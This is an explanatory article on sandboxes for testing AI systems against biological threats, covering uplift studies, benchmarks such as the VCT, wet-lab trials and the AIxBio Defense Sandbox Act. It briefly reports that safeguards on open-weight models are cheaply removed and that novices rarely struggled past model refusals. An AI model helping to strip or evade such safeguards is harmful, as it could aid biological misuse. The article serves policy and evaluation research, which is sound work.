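# Controlled Testing Sandboxes for AI Systems and Biological Threats

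## What is a testing sandbox for AI and biological threats?

In technology policy, a sandbox is a bounded, supervised environment where people test a system, tool or rule before wider use. The word comes from computing, where programmers run untrusted code in an isolated space so that faults cannot spread. American policy writers call the combination of artificial intelligence and biotechnology "AIxBio". An AIxBio sandbox would let people try an AI system on biological work that would be unsafe or unlawful to attempt outside it. The sandbox could consist of isolated computers, guarded data, a laboratory or a mix of these, with rules about who may enter and what may leave.

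The *AIxBio Defense Sandbox Act* (2024), which Representative Ro Khanna introduced in the U.S. Congress, is the best-known bill to carry the name. Under it, the Department of Defense would have planned a secure computing environment for promising projects to develop defence products, such as medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics) and new military materials. The bill's long title includes the word "testing", but this means checking whether the models and products work. No clause provides for measuring whether a model could help someone start an outbreak.

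### Dual use and the two kinds of model

Biology is dual-use, meaning that the knowledge and tools that help people treat disease can also help people cause it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe an example in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Vaccine researchers wanted to design an mpox vaccine with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures. Its developers had planned to block people from designing certain viral sequences through its online interface, and the researchers were at first locked out. They gained access after several weeks. Vaccine designers have to study a virus's proteins closely, and a filter that checks only the sequence cannot determine why someone submitted it. The National Academies also noted that basic research advances in small increments, which makes it very hard to decide in advance which pieces of information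 deserve protection.

Two kinds of AI model raise the problem in different ways. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained mainly on text and produces text, including explanations, plans and computer code. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Its output is a sequence or structure, which means little to a layperson.

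In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified to a House subcommittee that language models could increase the number of people capable of carrying out an attack, because they make expert knowledge easier to get. Design tools mostly serve people who are already experts, and the worry is that they could raise "the ceiling of harm", the severity of the worst thing a capable person could make. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, likewise list AI help with knowledge and AI-enabled design as separate sources of risk.

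Language models and design tools are becoming harder to separate. AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out long tasks with software tools, can operate a design tool for someone who could not have run it alone. The distinction still matters for testing, because evaluators can ask a language model questions in plain English and grade the answers, but they have to set a design tool computational problems. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives the example of Evo 2, a model of genomes whose biosecurity evaluation reused an existing benchmark of ordinary scientific performance. Pannu testified in December 2025 that the field still had no shared understanding of which design-tool capabilities are dangerous, or of how to evaluate them.

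### From a digital design to a physical threat

Neither kind of model makes anything physical by itself. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute, said in October 2026 that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack. A person would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

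Bioengineers describe their work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. The National Academies judged that AI helps most at the start of this cycle, by generating ideas and designs, and that it can also help researchers learn from their data. Building and testing remain laboratory work, and the committee called the gap between this work and the computer-based stages the "digital–physical divide". Companies that make DNA to order turn digital designs into physical material, which is why so much biosecurity policy concerns screening their orders and customers.

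An AI-generated design may also be wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to synthesize and evaluate the design before anyone knows whether it has any practical value or poses the risk the model predicted.

The protection the divide gives depends on what has to be made, and a single protein is far easier to make than a complete virus. In 2025 the National Academies found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. By December of that year, Pannu could cite researchers who had synthesized complete, viable AI-generated genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and skilled scientists did the laboratory work, so the result does not show that the physical barriers have gone, though automated laboratories could lower them further. The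 result does show that a careful assessment can quickly become outdated, which seems a fair argument for having somewhere to repeat the tests instead of commissioning a study every few years.

### The vocabulary of testing

Many of the tests discussed in this field are meant to estimate uplift. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) defines uplift as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system's help, compared with what that person could do without it. In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without the model. If 40% of the people with the model finish the task, against 30% of those with only the internet, the uplift is ten percentage points. The size of the uplift depends on the comparison group, so the same model might provide none over people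 who have good textbooks and an expert on call.

The Congressional Research Service uses the word more loosely, for any increase in a person's knowledge or skill in the biological sciences. That would cover every student who learns some biology from a chatbot. Such an increase does not by itself show that a person has become more able to do harm.

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. With a language model, people or other AI models try to draw out harmful capabilities that a routine questionnaire would miss. The technique can also be used outside AI. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill mainly about DNA orders, would have auditors red-team synthetic DNA sellers at random intervals to check whether their screening works.

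Tests also differ in where they happen. An in silico test runs entirely on computers, while a wet-lab test uses physical biological material, whether in a test tube or in living cells. In silico tests are quicker and carry no risk of a laboratory accident, but they often produce predictions that only a wet-lab test can confirm.

When a direct test would be too dangerous, evaluators can use a proxy task, which is harmless but requires similar skills. For example, they might test whether a design tool can make a harmless enzyme more stable, and treat success as partial evidence of its general ability in protein design. According to Pannu and colleagues, a good proxy measures the worrying capability accurately while keeping the risk of an accident as low as possible. These aims can conflict because the safest proxy may be the one that least resembles the dangerous task.

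An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone do harm. Tests of AI models can be information hazards, as can the models themselves. A list of questions that would show whether a model is dangerous may itself reveal which knowledge matters, and a detailed report of failures could help a misuser find the weakest system. Some companies have given this as their reason for not publishing the content of their biosecurity evaluations, which leaves outsiders unable to check the work. Pannu and colleagues suggest private, secure infrastructure through which developers could share evaluations with one another and with governments.

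### Three things called a sandbox

The proposals use one word for environments with quite different purposes.

| Kind of sandbox | What goes on trial | Who uses it | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-testing | An AI system's capacity to help someone cause biological harm | Government and independent evaluators, working with the developer | A reliable measurement, whether reassuring or alarming |
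| Development | AI-designed biological products, and the models that generate them | Project teams with defence funding and their partner laboratories | A product that works, such as an effective countermeasure |
| Governance | Biosecurity tools and methods of oversight | A standards agency with companies, academics and civil society | Evidence that a tool or rule lowers risk at a tolerable cost to legitimate work |

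Khanna's bill described a development sandbox. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* uses the governance meaning. It would have the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox". The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, made a related proposal earlier in *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*. It proposed a new government body that could pilot and refine biosecurity methods in a controlled sandbox.

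Newcomers would probably expect a sandbox to be a place for testing AI capabilities, but this meaning has the least textual support. The National Academies recommended in 2025 that the Department of Defense and the federal AI testing institute watch for new biological datasets and evaluate the AI capabilities that those data might make possible. They added, in a single sentence, that this evaluation could take place in a sandbox environment, but gave no design or budget for one. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's term for this is "evaluation program" rather than "sandbox".

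To illustrate the differences, suppose a small company builds a model that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target, and hopes to use it to develop antiviral drugs.

In a development sandbox, the company's scientists would get secure computing, useful data and a partner laboratory. They would generate candidate drugs, make the most promising ones and test whether they bind to the virus. The sandbox would be successful if one did, even if nobody there had asked what else the model could design.

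In a capability-testing sandbox, independent evaluators would give the same model proxy tasks and compare its designs with those from older tools. This would show how much the model adds to what someone intent on misuse could already do. If it adds almost nothing, the company could release it with some confidence. But the company might learn that the skill that makes the model good at finding drugs also makes it worrying.

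A governance sandbox would test different rules for using the same model. NIST and its partners might try one arrangement that checks each user's institution and another that logs every design. Red-teamers would pose as illegitimate customers, while vaccine laboratories would record how long they waited for access. The best arrangement would keep out the red-teamers without delaying laboratories the way the mpox researchers were delayed.

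The word "sandbox" also has two related but different meanings. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025), part of the annual defence act, defines an "artificial intelligence sandbox environment" as a secure, isolated computing environment where defence staff of any technical level can experiment with AI. This definition has no specific connection with biology. A regulatory sandbox is a temporary exemption from rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would give AI companies such exemptions, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* (2025). By contrast, the governance sandbox in the Senate biosecurity bill is a place to test rules, and the bill's text does not exempt participants from any.

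### Why ordinary testing may fall short

Much of the biological testing of AI systems does not need a sandbox. Developers already test their own models with question sets and hire red-teamers, and a harmless benchmark can run on an ordinary computer. The argument for a more secure environment applies to a smaller group of tests.

Developers train language models to refuse requests about biological weapons, which makes it harder to measure what the models know. A low score on the public version could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards kept it from answering. The distinction matters because safeguards can be removed. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing them from several open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, was cheap and fairly trivial. Evaluators may need a version with reduced refusals to learn what a model could contribute without its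 safeguards, but developers have good reason not to share such a version widely. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that access varies by developer even for ordinary evaluations, and that companies often define the scope of the testing themselves.

Data present a similar problem, because grading a model's answer requires knowing the right one, and for the most serious questions the right answer may be an information hazard or a state secret. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, developers need the government's information about biological threats to build meaningful safeguards, and federal agencies need access to the companies' advanced models to understand what those models can do. Neither side can readily make what it holds public. The National Academies report that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 therefore told the Department of Energy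 to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests.

Evaluators cannot tell from a sequence alone whether a new protein or genome works; at present someone has to make it and test it in a laboratory. When the design might be dangerous, the test could cause the kind of accident it was meant to help prevent. Pannu and colleagues note that this risk led the US government to ask for "peaceful proxy" evaluations. Without a laboratory, evaluators in a capability-testing sandbox would have to rely on such proxies or on computer predictions. With one, they could answer more questions, but the sandbox would need the same containment and oversight as any other facility that handles hazardous biological material.

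## What would the tests measure, and how well do they predict real danger?

Nobody can measure the danger directly by giving an AI system to people who intend harm and counting how many succeed. RAND's Steph Guerra says it is very hard to test the whole path from a model's answer to an attack, so her team and others rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Evaluators use four main kinds of test: question sets, computer-based tasks for AI agents, trials that compare people with and without AI, and trials in a physical laboratory. Realism increases in that order, and cost roughly does too. Results also differ by kind of test, as models that outscore virologists on written questions have so far given novices little measurable help in the laboratory.

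### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, measures knowledge of how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Scientists mostly learn this from practice, so the test covers more than textbook knowledge. It has 322 questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a model called Beam, puts the total at 279. Beam's developers left out the 172 questions that require images. Published VCT scores may therefore come from different sets of questions, and small gaps between models mean little.

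The marking is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the test in which each question came with 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer had to include every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random among five statements would be right about 3% of the time. Hindustan Times reported that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% when SecureBio gave them portions of the test. The leading models of early 2026 scored between 55% and 61%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, which they could do at work, so their low average does not mean that they are bad at their jobs.

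A question set leaves out most of what a person would have to do. The question writer has already noticed the fault, described it in the right technical terms and supplied the relevant details. A novice with a failed experiment may be unable to do any of this. The VCT also excludes explicitly hazardous material, so Beam's developers interpret it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

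Biology benchmarks were more informative when models scored low. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, points out that companies could use the results to help rule out risk while their models did worse than experts. That argument stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. The high score did not establish that the model was dangerous, but evaluators then needed other ways to find out whether it was.

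Most question sets don't need a sandbox. The main precaution is to keep the answers private, because a model that has seen them in training will look more capable than it is. People can also cheat, and a few of Zhang's participants found questions from two public benchmarks online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one of the benchmarks. A controlled environment is easier to justify for sets like the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons.

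### Computer-based tasks for AI agents

In an agent task, a model does a piece of work, such as analysing data or planning an experiment, instead of answering a question about it.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 such tasks for *LabBench* from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. (LAB-Bench is a separate, older question set.) They gave each agent the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and asked it to commit to the next step without seeing what the laboratory did. They marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with 95% intervals from about a third to about a half for both.

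The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge but had failed to apply it. This matters for estimates of risk because an experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not. The evidence is thin, however. Each agent attempted each task only once, and Reilly and his co-authors work for Gamow Labs, a company looking for partners for the project. Agents were also scored on whether they agreed with one laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only sensible choices.

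Agent tasks come closer to real work than question sets do, but they still cover only work done on a computer. They also favour the parts of biology that a computer can score. A plan can meet every criterion and still fail in the lab because the cells were unhealthy.

Evaluators have more reason to isolate an agent than a chatbot, since an agent can run programs and may have access to the internet. For harmless tasks, an ordinary isolated computer should be enough. If the task resembles designing something dangerous, a successful answer may itself need protection, so a purpose-built environment may be worthwhile.

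### Trials of people with and without AI

Neither kind of test shows what happens when a person uses the model. Zhang and colleagues studied this with 57 biology novices and eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background alternated between working with AI models and with the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did coding tasks under one of these two conditions. Participants with AI could use several models from early and mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

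Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as novices being "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so they rose about fourfold, from about 1:19 to roughly 1:5, while accuracy rose between three and four times. The effect is large by either measure, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

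On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices' scores rose from 10.4% with the internet to 41.3% with AI, above the experts' 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with AI on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

On many of the problem sets, however, the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a similar gap in a randomized study. Models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A benchmark score can therefore be a poor guide to what a model's users will achieve.

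One of the eight sets, a long virology problem, showed no benefit from AI. Novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the AI's advantage in finding it. If they are right, some of the uplift in other trials may come from faster searching. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem.

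The study has other weaknesses. Ten people completed most of the written questions, everyone knew whether they had AI, and the researchers could not rule out that some people in the control condition used a model elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure is worrying, but some of these people may have asked questions that never triggered a refusal.

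Experts are worth testing too. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists using its Mythos and Opus models worked faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology than colleagues who had only the internet. Every protocol still contained critical errors that would have made it fail in practice. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas.

Trials on harmless problems need supervision, monitored accounts and ethical review, but not a secure facility. If evaluators gave participants a model with reduced safeguards, or problems drawn from real threats, they would have to control what participants see and what they take home, which an ordinary university laboratory is not set up to do.

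### Wet-lab trials

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The non-profit Active Site ran their trial, the largest public one of its kind, in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

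Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no human guidance beyond safety training and an introduction to using AI. They worked on five tasks that modeled how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had submitted them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could contribute than what their public versions would allow.

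Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. They also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled the results across tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, which would raise a 20% chance to about 28%. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the chance of success somewhat or raising it a good deal. They put the probability that AI helped at about 85%. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison they had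 planned before the trial, because they added it afterward.

Even this trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, produce anything in quantity or keep it stable. They did the steps as separate exercises, some of them simplified. Public experiments have not yet shown whether AI helps people make disease-causing viruses or bacteria, which may behave differently from a harmless proxy. On the other hand, participants had only four hours' training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A more skilled or determined user might have got more help from the same models.

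Such a trial needs only modest containment. Hong and colleagues used a laboratory at biosafety level 2 (of four), with approval from an ethics board and advice from biosecurity specialists. A trial closer to a real threat would need far more than this.

#### What went wrong for the people with AI

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that the novices' instructions were often bad, so the result was not simply due to novices carrying out good instructions badly. The analysis reconstructed what the 77 people with AI had done in the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing the right components and a suitable method, both of which a computer can help with.

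By their last attempts, only 29 people were using components and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count implied a success rate of only 21%, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. The trial had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many of those 56 had also requested wrong components, and their notebooks showed that they went on to use the wrong ones.

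The 41% is an upper estimate of how novices would do with good advice. People who chose the right components may also have been more careful in the lab, so the others might not have done as well even with those components. Still, the reanalysis identifies a failure that better models could fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models did much worse with poorly written prompts.

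Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but no wet-lab result for novices using 2026 models appears to be public yet. The delay is hard to avoid. Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the trial, wrote that setting it up took four people more than a year and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so he sees skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether results from the quicker benchmarks still mean what people think they mean. This seems sensible, at least for models whose developers can still tighten safeguards after release.

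### What can a trial of 153 people rule out?

A trial can miss an effect that is really there. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task without AI and 10% would complete it with AI. For an evaluator comparing two equal groups, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each is:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

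Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The value of a depends on how strictly the evaluator guards against a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the customary 5% two-sided test. The value of b depends on the power wanted, and is 0.84 for 80%. The calculation is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

The trial would therefore need about 860 people in all. Trials of rare outcomes must be large because most participants fail in both groups, so the comparison depends on the few who succeed. The other rows below use the same formula. The last column uses it, rearranged, to show the chance of detecting each rise with 76 people per group, about the size of the Active Site trial.

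| True rise in completion | People needed per group for 80% power | Chance of detection with 76 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7.5% | about 1,470 | 10% |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 | 22% |
| 5% to 15% | about 140 | 55% |
| 5% to 20% | about 73 | 82% |

If AI had doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would have missed it more than three times in four. The result is much stronger evidence against a fourfold rise. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement but is somewhat more likely to detect it than a two-sided test. They calculated after the trial that they had had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

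Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than they had expected from pilot tests and consultation with experts.

The trial does not prove that AI gives novices no help. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. However, 73 of the 77 people with AI did not complete the core sequence, which is strong evidence against the fear that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist in eight weeks.

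Enlarging the trial would be expensive. At the Active Site trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, 860 people would cost more than $10 million, though the real figure would be lower because some costs are fixed. Evaluators can also get more information from each participant by recording how far people progress. Hong and colleagues did so, and found that a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of 22 monitored steps. But getting further before failing is not obviously dangerous.

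Even a precise estimate of uplift would not be an estimate of danger, because the number of attacks also depends on how many people try and what else stops them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' prediction that, if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, it would be accompanied by a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This prediction rests on judgement, and the experts and forecasters surveyed about the trial itself had overestimated how many novices would finish, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to do so.

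### Testing biological design tools

These trials are mostly informative about language models. With a biological design tool, an evaluator has to ask whether its designs work, how much they differ from what exists in nature, and whether older tools could have produced them. Giving the tool to novices would reveal little, since most could not interpret its output.

Work on AI-designed bacteriophages shows why these questions are hard to answer on a computer. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute generated the genomes with two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, and that 16 of the designs worked. The team had made 285, according to Pogled.info's Bulgarian article *Как изкуственият интелект проектира 16 синтетични вируса*, so the success rate was 5.6%. An evaluator who counted every design the team thought worth making as a success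 would have overstated the tool's ability about eighteenfold.

A low success rate does not rule out danger, because a laboratory that can make 285 designs may need only one to work. Evaluators would therefore have to report both the share of designs that succeeded and the number a user could realistically make and test.

Novelty is also open to dispute. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), by a blogger with an academic background in bacteriophages, argues that the work was much less creative than the headlines implied. The essay compares the work to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem, prompting it with the opening line, and claiming that it writes poetry. On this view, the tool produced variations on a known virus. That would still be a real capability, but counting successes alone cannot distinguish it from inventing something new. A good test would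 measure how far the results differ from known viruses and compare them with what simpler methods achieve from the same starting point.

Evaluators could not make and test designs this way if the results might infect people. A Microsoft team designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens to examine how well DNA sellers screen their orders, but did not make any of them to see whether they worked. Hindustan Times reported that the researchers had been warned that doing so might look like developing bioweapons. For the most worrying designs, evaluators therefore have to settle for predictions and proxies, and accept more uncertainty than they would with a language model.

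A controlled environment would probably add more to tests of design tools than it does to question sets. Evaluators could try a tool on restricted data, make only the harmless designs, and keep the rest inside the environment. They would still have to show that success with these harmless proxies predicts success with dangerous designs.

### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioterrorism often argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down, such as how to recognize by eye that cells are unhealthy. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn these skills from mentors in the laboratory, not from reading. If so, a model trained on text would lack the knowledge that matters most for this work.

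The argument is stronger when someone has to complete many steps in a row. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If AI helps with only one or two of the steps, the overall chance rises only slightly.

The arithmetic assumes one attempt at each step, but real experimenters try again. With two independent attempts per step, the chance of success at each step would rise to 75%, and the chance of completing all seven would rise to about 13%. That figure is too high for most novices, because retries use up time and materials, and someone who lacks a skill may fail for the same reason every time. But the conclusion depends heavily on how many attempts a person can make and how quickly they learn, both of which a trial can measure.

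Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their experience at SecureBio to answer the objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their co-authors, who together have about 60 years of laboratory experience, argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. In a passage quoted in Turner's *October 2026 links* (2026), they estimate that newcomers can learn many of the relevant techniques in days and become competent within a few weeks. They criticize biosecurity professionals for treating inexperience as a firm barrier when it may only be a delay, though they do not claim that anyone who learns these basics could immediately develop a weapon.

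The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this task to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Five people in that group completed the whole core sequence with only the internet to guide them. But more than nine in ten people in each group did not complete it, even with a stocked laboratory and all the materials. Lacking tacit knowledge seems to be a real obstacle that some novices can overcome, and its size varies by task.

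Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits Revill and Jefferson's argument that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video can show how a technique should look in a way that text cannot. Everyone in the trial could watch videos, so whatever novices learned from them raised the baseline and left less for AI to add.

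Automation might let people run experiments that they lack the manual skill to do themselves. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and the system ran more than 36,000 experiments on producing a harmless protein. It cut the cost from $698 to $422 per gram. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people still chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the biological materials during the project. The project shows that a model can direct physical experiments when experts have built the laboratory around it, but not that a novice could do the same. A company that owns such a laboratory can also check who is using it and for what.

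The objection is weakest for people who already have the skills. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might have a better chance of benefiting from AI. They can recognise bad advice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of bioweapons programmes, thinks the basic problem for novices is that anyone who needs the model's help will not know when it is wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author of the Active Site trial, says the field still lacks good data on whether AI is most helpful to experienced biologists or to people who are skilled at using AI. Recruiting for a trial that compared these two groups in the lab would be harder than recruiting undergraduates, but evaluators would learn more about the people most able to cause harm.

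## What did the AIxBio sandbox bill propose, and what became law?

Congress never passed Ro Khanna's AIxBio Defense Sandbox Act, but three months after he introduced it, it enacted a five-year pilot programme that grew out of the same proposal. The pilot is meant to find uses for AI in defence biotechnology. Neither the bill nor the law provides for testing whether an AI system could help someone cause biological harm.

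### From a policy paper to the defence bill

The idea came from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), on which Khanna served. In January 2024 the commission's staff published *Policy Options for AIxBio*, a list of ideas that the commissioners were still considering. One idea, described in a single sentence, was for the Department of Defense to set up an "AI and biotechnology sandbox". This would be a partnership between government and private organisations to develop near-term uses and pilot demonstrations of AI in biotechnology for national security. The staff took the idea from a proposed "Quantum Sandbox" in another House bill. They did not mention secure computers, restricted data or laboratories.

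The staff listed the sandbox among the options for supporting innovation. As a separate option for dealing with risk, Congress could authorise NIST, in consultation with the intelligence agencies, to set up an independent group to assess AI models for biological risks. The group would need people who understood both biotechnology and computer science, and it would have to work quickly enough not to hold up innovation. This option was much closer to a capability-testing sandbox, although the staff did not call it one.

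Only the innovation option went into the commission's proposals for the annual defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Members of Congress often attach smaller proposals to this act. In March 2024, NSCEB's *Policy Options to Promote Biotechnology in the Defense and Intelligence Communities* (2024) suggested provisions for the next defence and intelligence acts. It made the sandbox proposal firmer by having Congress require the department to create the partnership and have it running within a year. It left out the NIST risk group and mentioned misuse only once, when it argued that studying rival countries' biotechnology industries would help policymakers assess the risk.

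The commission later traced the enacted provision to proposals it made in May 2024, but the March paper had already included the sandbox. Also in May, the House Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation released its part of the House defence bill. Section 221 would have required the department to plan a "secure computing and data storage environment" called the AIxBio sandbox. This made the idea far more specific but less urgent, because the department would have had a year to write a plan instead of a year to get the sandbox running. The subcommittee's own summary was more cautious still, describing a plan on the "feasibility" of establishing the environment, although the clauses did not require a feasibility assessment.

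The House passed its defence bill in June, according to Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024). The bill, the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, still contained the sandbox plan, now as section 241. In July NSCEB (2024) announced that the House had included all six of NSCEB's recommendations for the defence act, thanks largely to Khanna, and that the Senate committee's bill included five.

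The Senate Armed Services Committee had taken a different approach in its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), reported on 8 July. Under section 236, the department would start a five-year pilot within a year, working through public-private partnerships, but the bill had no plan for a secure environment. The section's title refers to "near-term use cases" and to AI "toward biotechnology applications for national security", which is almost exactly how the commission's staff had described their sandbox in January.

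Khanna introduced H.R. 9626, the AIxBio Defense Sandbox Act, as a standalone bill in the U.S. Congress on 17 September 2024. By then the House had passed a sandbox plan as part of its defence bill. H.R. 9626 matches the subcommittee's section 221 word for word, apart from its short title and a few grammatical errors. Khanna may have wanted a separate bill in case the plan was dropped from the final defence act, but the text contains no explanation.

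### What H.R. 9626 would have required

The bill mainly would have required the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who leads the Pentagon's work on new technology, to write a plan for the sandbox in coordination with the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Several clauses set out what the sandbox "shall consist of" and what the Under Secretary "shall be responsible for", but they all specify what the plan must provide, so the department would have had to describe the sandbox without having to open it.

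AGORA's *H.R. 9626, DOD Secure Computing and Data Storage Plan Development*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, begins its summary by stating that the bill "establishes" a sandbox. The database marks the summary as not yet checked by a second editor.

**Computing.** The sandbox would have consisted of secure computers and data storage, assembled where feasible from what the department already had. The bill's examples of possible sources are the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the military's test ranges, and the Air Force's AI Accelerator. Reusing equipment would have kept the cost down, which mattered because the bill authorised no money. On funding, the plan only had to explain how the department would decide how much each project needed and for how long.

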